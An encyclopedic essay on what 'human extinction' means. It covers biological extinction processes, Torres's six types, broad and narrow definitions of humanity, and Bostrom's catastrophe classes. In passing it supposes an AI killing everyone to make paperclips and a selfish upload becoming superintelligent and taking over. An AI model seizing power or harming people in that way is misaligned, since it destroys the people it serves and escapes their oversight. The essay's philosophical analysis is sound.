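# Types of human extinction: dying out, being replaced and becoming posthuman

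## What extinction means in biology and in talk about humanity

Human extinction is the disappearance of humankind, whether through a catastrophe, a long decline in births or a change into something else. Philosophers, biologists and writers on technology disagree about what exactly has to disappear. Their disagreement affects how to interpret a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. The signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

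The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and a former president of Estonia. The list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes Ted Lieu, a US congressman, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. The organisation kept the statement to one short sentence to make severe risks easier to talk about, which left no room to define extinction.

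Suppose that one signer takes "extinction" to mean that the last member of *Homo sapiens* has died. Another thinks of humanity as *Homo sapiens* together with any conscious beings that descend from us or that we build. Both can sign in good faith, but they would disagree about a future in which such beings flourish and no *Homo sapiens* is left. The first would consider it the disaster that the statement was meant to prevent, while the second would think humanity had survived in a new form.

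Émile Torres, a philosopher who works on the ethics of human extinction, reports that one signer, Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed up in 2018 to have a company named Nectome preserve his brain, and that he felt fairly sure minds would be digitized in his lifetime. This does not show what Altman meant by "extinction" when he signed the statement, and his expectations alone do not support the charge in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) that the statement conceals a special meaning of the word.

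### How biologists use the word

In biology, a species goes extinct when its last member dies. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, gives the example of the dodo and notes that scientists usually establish extinction in retrospect. The concept is only about two centuries old. Before then, most educated people in the West believed in a Great Chain of Being, an ordering of all creatures whose completeness reflected God's perfection, so no species could ever disappear. According to Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, that belief lasted until the early 1800s, when Georges Cuvier and others refuted it. Today hardly anyone disputes that most species that ever lived are extinct. Alroy and Brook, in *What is extinction research?*, also apply the word to languages and ecosystems, and require only "a reproducing community of individuals that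 may collectively cease to exist".

A species whose last member has died may still have living descendants. Dinosaurs left birds, for example, while the dodo left no descendants. Biologists use the term phyletic extinction, or pseudoextinction, when a species ends by evolving into another, so that its lineage continues. This need not involve an unusual number of deaths. Each generation reproduces as usual, and after enough generations the animals differ so much from their ancestors that taxonomists give them a new name.

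*Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates* (Silvestro, Warnock and colleagues, 2018) sorts the beginnings and endings of species into four processes. Anagenesis is change along a single line of descent. Cladogenesis is the splitting of a line, and it takes two forms, depending on whether the parent species survives.

| Process | Parent species | New species |
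|---|---|---|
| Anagenesis | Ends | One |
| Cladogenesis by bifurcation | Ends | Two |
| Cladogenesis by budding | Survives | One |
| Extinction without replacement | Ends | None |

Biologists themselves have run into trouble by using one word for several of these endings. A palaeontologist who counts the species that vanish from the fossil record counts all of them. Write μ for the rate of extinction without replacement, λ for the rate at which lineages branch, β for the share of branchings that are bifurcations, and α for the rate of anagenesis. The extinction rate in the fossil record is then

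E = μ + βλ + α.

Biologists who work from the family tree of living species estimate only μ, because such a tree does not show whether one species in a lineage turned into another. They can therefore get an extinction rate of zero for a group in which species after species disappeared in this way. Silvestro and his colleagues compared fossils with family trees for nine groups. Under the standard model, the two kinds of evidence agreed for only three groups. When the researchers allowed for the different ways in which species arise, the evidence agreed for eight. Much of a long-standing puzzle about extinction rates was therefore due to differences in what each method counted as an extinction.

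One disputed case comes from human ancestry. *Australopithecus anamensis* and *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species to which the skeleton Lucy belongs, lived in East Africa between about 4.2 and 3 million years ago. Palaeontologists widely accepted that the older species had evolved into the younger by anagenesis. In *Phylogeny of early Australopithecus*, Haile-Selassie (2010) even put the word "species" in quotation marks, because on the fossils then known the two names seemed to refer to earlier and later parts of a single evolving lineage.

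In 2016 fieldworkers at Woranso-Mille in Ethiopia recovered a nearly complete skull, 3.8 million years old. Haile-Selassie, Melillo and colleagues (2019), in *A 3.8-million-year-old hominin cranium from Woranso-Mille, Ethiopia*, assigned it to *A. anamensis* because of its canine tooth, upper jaw and temporal bone. The skull narrows sharply behind the eye sockets. A 3.9-million-year-old forehead bone from Belohdelie, in the same region, lacks this sharp narrowing, so they assigned it to *A. afarensis*. If they are right, the two species lived at the same time for at least 100,000 years. *A. afarensis* would then have branched off from *A. anamensis*, because a species that had wholly turned into another could not have gone on living beside it. The argument depends heavily on the one forehead bone, as Scientific American's *The Face of the Earliest Human Ancestor, Revealed* makes clear, and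 Haile-Selassie and colleagues still allow that *A. afarensis* descends from *A. anamensis* in some way.

Our own species may also come from a split. *Phylogeny, ancestors, and anagenesis in the hominin fossil record* (Parins-Fukuchi, Greiner and colleagues, 2019) found support for the idea that *Homo heidelbergensis* was the ancestor of both *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals.

Where anagenesis does happen, there is no day on which one species becomes the next, because every animal in the line is about as similar to its parents as we are to ours. *Coiling directions in the planktonic foraminifer Pulleniatina*, a 2021 study of shelled plankton, says that fossil species names "chop evolving lineages up into arbitrary segments". Other specialists could often place the cuts elsewhere just as well. Where the name changes along a line is a matter of convention, but renaming the fossils does not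 alter whether the line branched, whether two populations were alive at once or whether any descendants remain. If *Homo sapiens* changed slowly enough into something else, the date of its extinction would be partly a taxonomist's choice, but it would have descendants whichever date was chosen.

### Species, persons and civilization

So far "human" has meant a member of *Homo sapiens*. (Strictly, it covers the whole genus *Homo*, but we are the only species left.) In this sense, humanity lasts as long as any of us is alive. People also use "human" and "humanity" in other senses, and Finneron-Burns uses a set of imaginary cases to distinguish these meanings.

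In one of them, a virus spreads across the Earth and takes away people's ability to reason. The survivors are still *Homo sapiens*, with the same bodies and much the same genes, but they no longer have complex language, make music or make scientific discoveries. Someone who feels that humanity has ended in this story is using "humanity" to mean beings with certain capacities. The philosopher Johann Frick's list of what he finds special about humanity is similar: complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art and a sense of history. The list doesn't include ancestry or anatomy. A creature of another species might have everything on it, and so perhaps might something that isn't biological.

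Another case, which Finneron-Burns takes from Frick, leaves both the species and its capacities in place. Humans go on existing, but each generation starts from scratch, with no knowledge that an earlier one ever lived. Frick thinks that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. These generations have no continuing civilization, in which people inherit languages, institutions and unfinished work and pass them on. The philosopher Toby Ord has something similar in mind when he writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that cooperation let humans form something greater than themselves. Humanity in this sense can persist while every person in it is replaced, as nearly everyone has been since 1900. It could also end while people remain. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that spares one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. The species survives for now,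 and the two can still reason and talk, but they no longer belong to a civilization.

Today the human species, the capacities and the civilization exist together, so people seldom have to specify which they mean by "humanity" in everyday talk. Writers on future technology do, because in many of the futures they describe, one survives without another.

### Posthumans, uploads and successors

A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or was made by them and has capacities far beyond those of present humans. Torres describes one way posthumans might arise. Genetic engineers alter human genes so heavily that a new species exists within one or two generations. Its members then connect their brains to computers and stop their bodies from ageing. They could still die by accident or violence, but not of old age.

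Uploading, a more radical route, means transferring a mind from a brain to a computer that emulates the brain's processes. Nobody has done this with a human being. An upload would have no human body or DNA, but if the procedure worked, its memories and character would come from a human.

"Successor" is the widest of these terms. It covers any being, biological or artificial, that comes after *Homo sapiens* and owes its existence to us. An engineered species, a population of uploads, or AI systems that never had human bodies would all qualify. Some writers add conditions such as consciousness or a moral status comparable to ours. Torres uses this idea to define the main outcomes. "Terminal extinction" is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, whether or not we leave successors, and "final extinction" is our disappearance without any.

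Biologists' terms fit some of these futures better than others. If the entire human population gradually engineered itself into a new species, that would be artificial anagenesis. If only some people changed themselves, the new species would have budded off from *Homo sapiens*, which might then live on beside it or die out later. Intelligent machines fit none of the four processes in the table, which all require a line of parents and offspring. No such line runs from humans to machines, although humans might pass on knowledge, language and even values to them.

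Three terms recur in the debate about these futures. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology and, in time, have the chance to become posthuman. Longtermism is the view that improving the very distant future, when far more people may live than are alive today, is among the most important moral tasks. TESCREAL is an acronym that two critics, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, use for seven movements they regard as one overlapping bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. A person can accept one of the seven without accepting the others.

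### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

People who agree on what "human" means can still disagree about what would be bad about human extinction. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state of no longer existing, and compares them to dying and being dead. One person may dread only the pain of dying, while another may also dread no longer existing and would mind even a painless death.

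In an example from Torres, two people agree that it would be bad if a pandemic caused our extinction. One is concerned only with the suffering and early deaths of some 8 billion people. On this view, people who never come to exist cannot be harmed. The other thinks the deaths are terrible but that the greater loss is all the people who would have lived later. The astronomer Carl Sagan once estimated their number at about 500 trillion, assuming that humanity lasts another 10 million years, with a steady population of roughly 5 billion and lives of about a century.

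The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a well-known test of this disagreement, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because only the war that kills everyone rules out the entire human future. Someone who agrees with him has a reason to put much more effort into preventing the last 1 per cent of deaths than their number alone would justify. That reason doesn't apply to people who think all the badness lies in Going Extinct, though they may still want very much to prevent either war.

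Extinction through war or a pandemic would combine a deadly process with the state of being extinct, but extinction could also happen without anyone being killed. If everyone freely decided to have no children, the species would be gone in little more than a century. A person who objects only to Going Extinct may find little wrong with that, apart from any loneliness and hardship the last generation suffers. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime conceivable. Gradual change into another species raises a further difficulty, because the process might harm nobody and our descendants would still exist afterwards. Whether Sidgwick's objection would apply in that case depends on whether those descendants would have the kind of lives whose loss he feared.

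## Torres's six types of human extinction

A war that killed everyone and a slow change into another species would both leave a world without *Homo sapiens*, but most people would hesitate to describe them in the same words. Torres (2024) distinguishes at least six types of extinction in *Human Extinction*, a history of ideas about the end of humankind. Five are terminal, final, normative, phyletic and premature extinction, and the sixth is most probably demographic extinction.

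Torres has defined terminal, final and normative extinction in articles for general readers, and phyletic extinction in a comment on a philosophy website. Premature extinction appears after terminal, final and normative extinction in the show notes to FUTURES Podcast's *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller* (2023), and its name suggests roughly what it means. Of the six types, demographic extinction has the least certain name and definition.

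### Building up from a minimal definition

On a minimal definition, humanity has gone extinct if some members of humanity exist at a time T1 and none exist at a later time T2. The cause, the length of the absence and what else is alive at T2 don't matter. The definition also applies to gradual change, since a species can have clear members at T1 and clearly none at T2 even if no single day marks its end.

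Humanity is extinct only when there are no survivors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a disaster that killed billions would fall short of extinction. Losing a population large enough to sustain itself would also fall short. Estimates of the smallest viable human population range from 150 to 40,000 people, according to Torres (2025) in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. A group of 50 survivors might have too little genetic diversity to last, but the species would not be extinct until the last of them died.

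Demographic extinction is probably the same as extinction under the minimal definition, in which the population falls from some positive number to zero. The other types add conditions. To state them exactly, let h be the number of living members of *Homo sapiens*, s the number of successors, and q the number of successors with some required property, such as consciousness. Let T2 be the moment when h reaches zero.

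| Type | Condition |
|---|---|
| Demographic | h is above zero before T2 and zero at T2 |
| Phyletic | h reaches zero because *Homo sapiens* has turned into another species |
| Terminal | h is zero at T2 and at every later time |
| Final | h and s are both zero at T2 and at every later time |
| Normative | h and q are both zero at T2 and at every later time, but successors exist |
| Premature | h reaches zero before humanity has reached some goal or stage |

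To explain normative extinction, Torres describes a world like ours whose inhabitants do experiments, write poetry and sit in bars but have no conscious experiences. If such machines replaced us, a person who thinks nothing has value without consciousness would consider the result no better than an empty planet. Other people might require our successors to have a certain moral status, either instead of consciousness or in addition to it. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether normative extinction had happened. They could not disagree in this way about terminal extinction if they agreed on who belongs to *Homo sapiens*.

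Judging an extinction premature also requires an outside standard. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves objects to defining an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, partly because our species will certainly go extinct at some point. A useful concept of catastrophe has to distinguish an end that comes too soon from one that comes eventually. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does this by including the word "premature" in his classification of catastrophes.

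Extinction might count as "too soon" if it left a project unfinished. Mantella (2026), in *La dictadura del futuro*, reports that Torres would think it a pity if we died out before science had given us a complete picture of reality. Torres treats this as a preference rather than a moral claim. Someone with no such project in mind would need another way to define "too soon".

### How the types are related

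Final extinction entails terminal extinction, as Torres points out in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*. If *Homo sapiens* and its successors are both gone forever, then *Homo sapiens* is gone forever. The reverse does not hold, because our species could disappear after engineering a new one. Terminal extinction in turn entails demographic extinction, but not the reverse, because a population could fall to zero and later come back.

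Normative extinction is a kind of terminal extinction. It requires successors, so it rules out final extinction. On Torres's account, an AI that killed everyone and went on to make paperclips would cause terminal and normative extinction but not final extinction. Premature extinction can accompany any of the other types.

Phyletic extinction is harder to classify. In the comments under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, which announced Torres's survey of philosophers, Torres defined it as *Homo sapiens* becoming a new posthuman species. If the whole population changes, h falls to zero while our descendants live on, so the extinction appears to be terminal but not final. It would not be terminal if the posthumans later recreated *Homo sapiens* from stored DNA.

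If only part of the population changes, *Homo sapiens* has not yet gone extinct. In Torres's example of genetically engineered posthumans, the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* die out later. This is still terminal but not final extinction, although *Homo sapiens* as a whole has not evolved into anything else.

Mantella uses "normative extinction" more loosely, for the loss of one or more properties that we value, and argues that it could happen without phyletic extinction. His example is the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, in which *Homo sapiens* survives but, as he sees it, humanity is gone. Neither this case nor the imaginary virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason is extinction of any type on the table's definition, because h never reaches zero. Calling either one extinction requires changing who counts as a member of humanity. Finneron-Burns describes Torres as distinguishing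 senses of "extinction", while her own paper distinguishes senses of "humanity".

The line between terminal and final extinction is only as clear as the idea of a successor. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, a 2023 article for the magazine Salon, Torres describes a successor as "anything that succeeds or comes after us". Taken literally, this could include crows and beetles, so an asteroid that killed all humans but spared beetles would not cause final extinction. Requiring that a successor owe its existence to us would exclude crows and beetles, but arguably not dogs, since people bred them from wolves. Torres also writes of successors that "take our place", which is probably the intended meaning. This would exclude dogs, since they would not take over our science or our cities, but the definition of final extinction doesn't specify how much of our place a successor must take.

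### The narrow and broad definitions

The table uses the narrow definition of humanity, which counts only *Homo sapiens*. The broad definition adds our successors, and Torres has worded it in several ways. In a February 2023 essay for the magazine Aeon, Torres called these successors our "descendants", a word that fits machines badly. In a later article for doctors, Torres included non-biological successors. The definition in the Salon article includes only successors that are conscious and have a certain moral status.

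The effect of switching definitions is easy to work out. On the broad definition the number of humans is

b = h + q,

because only successors with the required property count. Terminal extinction now requires b to be zero at T2 and at every later time, so both h and q must be zero. There are two ways for that to happen. Either we have no successors, which is final extinction on the narrow definition, or we have successors that lack the required property, which is normative extinction on the narrow definition. A person who uses the broad definition and fears terminal extinction therefore fears just what a user of the narrow definition would call final or normative extinction.

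Some people might accept any successor at all. In that case, q equals s, terminal extinction cannot happen without final extinction, and normative extinction is impossible.

If suitable successors outlive *Homo sapiens* by a million years, humanity ends with the last *Homo sapiens* under the narrow definition, but a million years later under the broad one.

Torres applies the distinction to people in Silicon Valley who want digital posthumans to take our place. In AMA Journal of Ethics' *Author Interview* (2025), Torres calls such a replacement a kind of human extinction, but adds that its advocates would not, given how they understand the term. This is true of anyone who holds the broad definition, but not of everyone in the movements that Torres criticises. EA Forum's *Human extinction*, an entry on the main online forum of the effective altruism movement, defines the term as the destruction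 of all members of the species *Homo sapiens*. This is a narrow definition, which applies even if humans have successors.

People also disagree about who counts as human in cases that don't involve machines. A commenter on the announcement of Torres's survey described eternal life as about as unhuman as anything imaginable and treated "human" as a biological category. Torres replied that, on the standard Christian account, people with glorified bodies after the resurrection would still be fundamentally human. If so, the end of the world would not be human extinction even by the minimal definition, since humans would exist at every later date.

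### Three cases

Suppose an asteroid hits the Earth next year and kills everyone within months, and no AI system keeps running. This is terminal and final extinction on the narrow definition, and by almost any standard it is premature. The same is true on the broad definition, because there are no successors.

If the impact instead happened a few centuries later, when conscious machines had settled on Mars, every member of *Homo sapiens* would still die. Under the narrow definition, this would still be terminal extinction, but no longer final extinction. Under the broad definition, humanity would suffer an enormous loss of life but would not go extinct.

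In the second case everyone freely decides to have no children, and the last person dies about a century later. The decision need not be unanimous, because the population would also disappear if fertility stayed below the replacement level for long enough. The classifications are the same as for the asteroid. With no successors, the extinction is terminal and final on both definitions. If the last generation builds conscious machines and leaves the world to them, the extinction is terminal but not final on the narrow definition, and on the broad one it is not extinction.

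The third case separates demographic from terminal extinction. A pandemic kills everyone, but an automated laboratory holds frozen embryos. Two hundred years later, it thaws them and brings them to term in artificial wombs, and the children found a new population. No people existed for two centuries, so the minimal definition applies, but the extinction was not terminal. If the laboratory's power had failed in the 150th year, it would have been. An observer at the time of the pandemic could not have known which kind of extinction it was, because terminal extinction depends on whether people ever exist again.

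The case also depends on what counts as a member of the species. Someone who counts a frozen embryo as a living member of *Homo sapiens* would say that h never reached zero. Whether the children belong to the species could also depend on how much the laboratory edited their genes. Conservationists sometimes change the genes of the species they are trying to save, through breeding programmes or synthetic biology, and *The ethics of species extinctions* raises the question of whether the resulting population still belongs to the same species. If the laboratory edited one gene to protect the embryos from the virus, few people would think it had made a new species. With enough editing, the children would belong to a new species, and *Homo sapiens* would have gone terminally extinct and left a successor after a gap of 200 years.

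On the broad definition, humanity was never absent if conscious machines with the right moral status looked after the embryos. Timers and pumps do not count as human, so if they alone ran the laboratory, there was still a gap in humanity's existence.

| Case | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid, no successors | Terminal and final | Terminal and final |
| Asteroid, conscious machines survive | Terminal, not final | No extinction |
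| Universal childlessness, no successors | Terminal and final | Terminal and final |
| Universal childlessness, conscious machines inherit | Terminal, not final | No extinction |
| Frozen embryos, simple automation | Demographic only | Demographic only |
| Frozen embryos, conscious machines in charge | Demographic only | No extinction |

The table is based on the assumptions that the machines meet whatever conditions the broad definition sets, that frozen embryos do not count as people, and that the restored population belongs to *Homo sapiens* and never dies out. In every pair of rows, the two definitions give different results only when suitable successors exist.

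### What most people mean by "human extinction"

Torres has given two different accounts of what "human extinction" ordinarily means. In the Aeon essay of February 2023, Torres described the "prototypical conception" as final extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever and leaves no successors. In the Salon article of June 2023, Torres wrote that the term means terminal extinction "for most of us". Torres made much the same claim in two articles in 2025.

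In the Daily Nous comments, which predate the book, Torres used "terminal extinction" to mean that the population dwindles to zero, this remains so forever, and we leave no successors. Torres now calls this "final extinction".

The Aeon and Salon accounts are compatible if a prototype is a typical example and not a definition. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but a penguin is still a bird. People probably picture human extinction as deserted cities and no successors, but they may still use the term whenever our species has gone for good, whatever follows. The Aeon essay fits this reading, because Torres also writes in it that most people equate "human" with our species.

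This makes the two articles consistent, but it does not show that the Salon article is right about most people. Every final extinction is also a terminal one, so a person who calls a deadly asteroid strike "extinction" could have either concept in mind. The two concepts differ only when humanity has successors, a case most people have probably never considered. Torres argues in the Salon article that some people who warn of extinction do not mean what the public means by it. That is true only if the public would consider humanity extinct in a flourishing posthuman world without *Homo sapiens*, and Torres cites no survey on this point.

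Mantella, by contrast, suspects that almost anyone in the West would care little about leaving *Homo sapiens* behind, provided that they could still feel, think, speak and judge. Like Torres, he has no survey. But he is guessing what people value and Torres is guessing how they use a word, so both could be right. A person might agree that becoming posthuman would be human extinction and still not mind it.

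### How the end comes, who dies early and who decides

Apart from phyletic extinction, which specifies how extinction happens, the types classify extinction by who exists and when. The asteroid and the decision to have no children therefore receive the same labels, though the asteroid cuts short billions of lives and the decision need not shorten any. Torres addresses how extinction happens separately, by distinguishing Going Extinct from Being Extinct.

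Nearly everyone accepts what Torres calls the consensus view, that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death. Torres and others who hold equivalence views think these harms are the only bad thing about extinction, while people who hold further-loss views think Being Extinct is also bad.

The difference between terminal and final extinction matters far more to people who hold a further-loss view than to equivalence theorists. If what we lose by Being Extinct is future happiness or knowledge, successors might supply it, and terminal extinction could then seem a small loss or none. To an equivalence theorist, successors do not change how bad our extinction was, unless their presence changes what people went through as it happened. Torres's types therefore matter more morally in theories that Torres rejects than in Torres's own, but they still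 help Torres work out what other people are hoping for or trying to prevent.

Even a voluntary end might involve many early deaths. In *Human Extinction*, the demographers Swanson and Tayman (2025) estimate that if births stopped and society collapsed, our species could be gone by around 2089, though another of their projections gives a date around 2359. A child born in 2025 would be 64 in 2089, so if the earlier date is right, many of the last people would die younger than they might have expected. That is plausible, since fewer and fewer people of working age would be left to grow food and staff hospitals. An equivalence theorist who sees nothing wrong with universal childlessness in principle could object strongly to that version of it.

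The labels also don't depend on consent. If a government secretly put a drug in the world's water supply that made everyone infertile but was otherwise harmless, the result would be terminal and final extinction, just as if everyone had chosen not to have children. The consensus view would cover the grief of people who had wanted families, but it doesn't explicitly cover their lack of choice.

Contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject, handles the case better. Finneron-Burns argues that, under this theory, nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if the extinction had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people now alive. Extinction through secret sterilisation would fail that test, but extinction that everyone freely chose might pass it.

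Replacement by successors can differ in the same way. People all over the world might agree, over several generations, to let an engineered species take their place, or a single laboratory might build the successors without asking anyone else. If *Homo sapiens* then disappeared for good, either case would be terminal extinction without final extinction.

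## The view that humanity includes its descendants, whatever they are

On the broad definition, humanity might survive in either of those cases, because the beings that replaced *Homo sapiens* might themselves belong to humanity. Its best-known defenders are the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who all wrote about it at Oxford. Bostrom and Ord needed a definition of humanity to define existential catastrophe, which for both of them means, roughly, the extinction of humanity or the permanent loss of most of its potential. Greaves and MacAskill needed one to estimate how many people might live in the future.

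Ord's *The Precipice* focuses on humanity's potential, but Ord does not dismiss animals, the environment or whatever comes after us. "It is not that I think only humans count," he writes in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. He singles out humans because they are the only beings we know of that can respond to moral reasons, and so decide to do what is best. If we died out, whales and forests would lose the only creatures we know of that can choose to protect them. On this account, humans are important largely because of this ability, which would outlast us if we gave rise to other beings that shared it.

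The broad definition can also include our ancestors. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice*, Ord says that humanity has existed for 200,000 years if we count only *Homo sapiens*, and for longer on a broader definition. If earlier species of *Homo* were part of humanity, then humanity has already survived at least one change of species, which hardly anyone considers a disaster.

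### Three definitions compared

In 2013 Bostrom defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Ord's definition includes any "new kinds of moral agents" that we give rise to. In a footnote to *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to refer both to *Homo sapiens* and to "whatever descendants with at least ...", including descendants that belong to another species or are not biological.

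Moral agency differs from moral status. A moral agent can act on moral reasons, while a being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. A newborn baby has moral status but is not yet a moral agent. Ord's condition therefore concerns whether our successors can act on moral reasons, while Greaves and MacAskill's concerns what we would owe them. Bostrom's wording requires neither agency nor status.

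| Beings | Bostrom (2013) | Ord | Greaves and MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered species with minds like ours | Included | Included | Included |
| Conscious machines that cannot grasp moral reasons | Included, if intelligent | Excluded | Included, if their status is comparable |
| Machines that act on moral reasons but feel nothing | Included | Included, if agency does not require consciousness | Excluded, if moral status requires consciousness |
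| An intelligent species that evolves from rats after we die out | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Humans who have lost the ability to reason | Doubtful | Included | Included |

All three definitions exclude aliens, however intelligent or kind, because aliens come neither from Earth nor from us. Bostrom's wording would include the rats, because it requires that intelligent life originate on Earth, not that it descend from humans. Yet he had written in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that the fate of a species that evolved to fill our place would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Convergence Analysis avoids this conflict by referring to humanity or its "descendants".

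The definition of humanity greatly affects how many future humans are counted in the estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use. These estimates cover several scenarios, with and without digital minds. If civilization stays on Earth for about as long as a typical mammalian species lasts, the estimate is 10^14 lives without digital minds and 10^18 with them. If it spreads across the Milky Way, the figures are 10^36 and 10^45. In that scenario, digital lives outnumber biological ones by a factor of a billion, so nearly all humans would be digital if digital descendants count as human.

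Greaves and MacAskill argue for counting such minds because the leading theories in the philosophy of mind support the idea that consciousness could exist in a computer, and because conscious machines could plausibly have a moral status at least comparable to ours. They could make the same argument without calling a digital mind human if they always wrote "sentient being", as they often do. In their footnote, they explain how they will use the word "human" and don't claim that most people use it that way.

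### Bostrom's argument from what we value

Bostrom gives his main argument for dropping the species from the definition in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The argument has the following steps, the first of which is implicit in the paper.

1. To decide whether some future would be a catastrophe, we should look at what we have reason to value.
2. Biologists decide whether two populations belong to the same species by criteria such as whether they can interbreed.
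3. We have no grounds for thinking that such criteria pick out the things we have reason to value.
4. Our descendants could therefore stop being *Homo sapiens*, by evolving or by modifying themselves, without losing what we have reason to value.
5. Such a change "need not be in any sense a catastrophe", and it might be very desirable, depending on what we changed into.

Suppose that doctors cure a deadly disease with a treatment that also rearranges people's chromosomes. Treated people can have children with one another but not with anyone untreated. Once everyone has taken the treatment, nobody alive could interbreed with the humans of today, and by that criterion a new species has replaced ours. But they are still the same people, with the same friends, memories and languages, and it would be very strange to mourn the change as the end of humanity.

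An example like this makes the argument hard to resist, but Bostrom concludes only that losing our species identity *need not* be a catastrophe, which leaves open how often it would be one. The patients keep nearly everything about themselves. A population of machines that had never been human might keep much less, and the argument does not establish whether that would be enough. It also does not show that the species has no value. Someone could think *Homo sapiens* worth preserving for its own sake, as many people think of tigers, and still decide that curing the disease mattered more.

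The argument's conclusion also doesn't require the wider definition, since someone could accept all five steps, keep the narrow definition and say that human extinction need not be a catastrophe. Bostrom instead widens the word "humanity" so that he can still treat humanity's premature extinction as a catastrophe. Both usages can express the same values, but people who use different ones may misunderstand each other, as the signers of the 2023 statement on AI risk might.

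Finneron-Burns describes Bostrom as accepting this counterintuitive implication. She argues that humanity requires human bodies as well as human abilities. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further than Bostrom and argues that we should let ourselves be replaced by machines that would live better lives than ours.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom built his classifications of catastrophe around this wider idea of humanity. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided such risks into four classes, named partly after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

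| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster | Someone engineers and releases a doomsday virus |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | A world government permanently stops technological progress |
| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable | A single selfish upload makes itself superintelligent and takes over |
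| Whimper | A posthuman civilization arises and then gradually loses all or nearly all of what we value | Competition drives out the ways of life that we care about |

In the whimper scenario, uploads and intelligent machines could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than people do. Suppose some of them spend part of their resources on things like play, which Bostrom calls hobbies, while others spend everything on growth. Unless something protects the hobbyists' property, the others will outcompete them, and the hobbyists may eventually die out. The activities that win might not even involve consciousness. Bostrom thinks this may be preventable only if one authority, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, offsets the hobbyists' disadvantage, for example by taxing those without hobbies. A society that did so alone would fall behind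 its rivals.

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. That figure covers all four classes of disaster, so it is not an estimate of the chance that everyone will die.

His 2009 paper grouped humanity's possible futures differently, into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. By 2013 he had made collapse and plateau into forms of stagnation, and had replaced posthumanity as the yardstick with technological maturity. This is the point at which a civilization's productivity and control over nature come close to the greatest that anyone could achieve. The four classes of 2013 are:

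| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good |

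These classes roughly match the older ones. A bang had to be fairly sudden, whereas extinction in the 2013 scheme can be slow. A whimper counts as subsequent ruination if the posthuman civilization could have avoided it, and as a flawed realization if the decline was built in from the start.

### Where Bostrom's classes and Torres's types come apart

Torres's types describe who exists and when, while Bostrom's classes describe how much of a good future humanity gets. The table matches them as closely as possible, using the narrow definition for Torres's types.

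| Bostrom (2002) | Bostrom (2013) | Nearest of Torres's types |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | Final, and usually premature |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Usually none, because *Homo sapiens* survives |
| Shriek | Flawed realization | None if *Homo sapiens* survives; terminal if it does not, and normative if its successors lack something essential |
| Whimper | Subsequent ruination | None or terminal, depending on whether *Homo sapiens* is still alive |

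The table leaves out the outcome where the two classifications differ most. If *Homo sapiens* turned into a flourishing posthuman species, Torres would call it phyletic extinction. Bostrom's classes of catastrophe don't include this outcome, because he thinks it could be a success.

One of Bostrom's crunches, however, would involve phyletic extinction, even though he classes crunches as scenarios in which human life continues. He imagines that people with less intellectual ability go on having more children for so long that we evolve into a less intelligent species, which he names *homo philoprogenitus*, "lover of many offspring". He considers this unlikely to matter, since evolution is slow, genetic engineering is advancing quickly and IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century.

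Torres and Bostrom agree on what a world of unconscious machines would lack, but they classify it differently. Torres counts it as a kind of extinction, called normative extinction. In 2013, Bostrom discussed such a world as a flawed realization, a kind of failure in which there is great wealth but arguably nobody to enjoy it.

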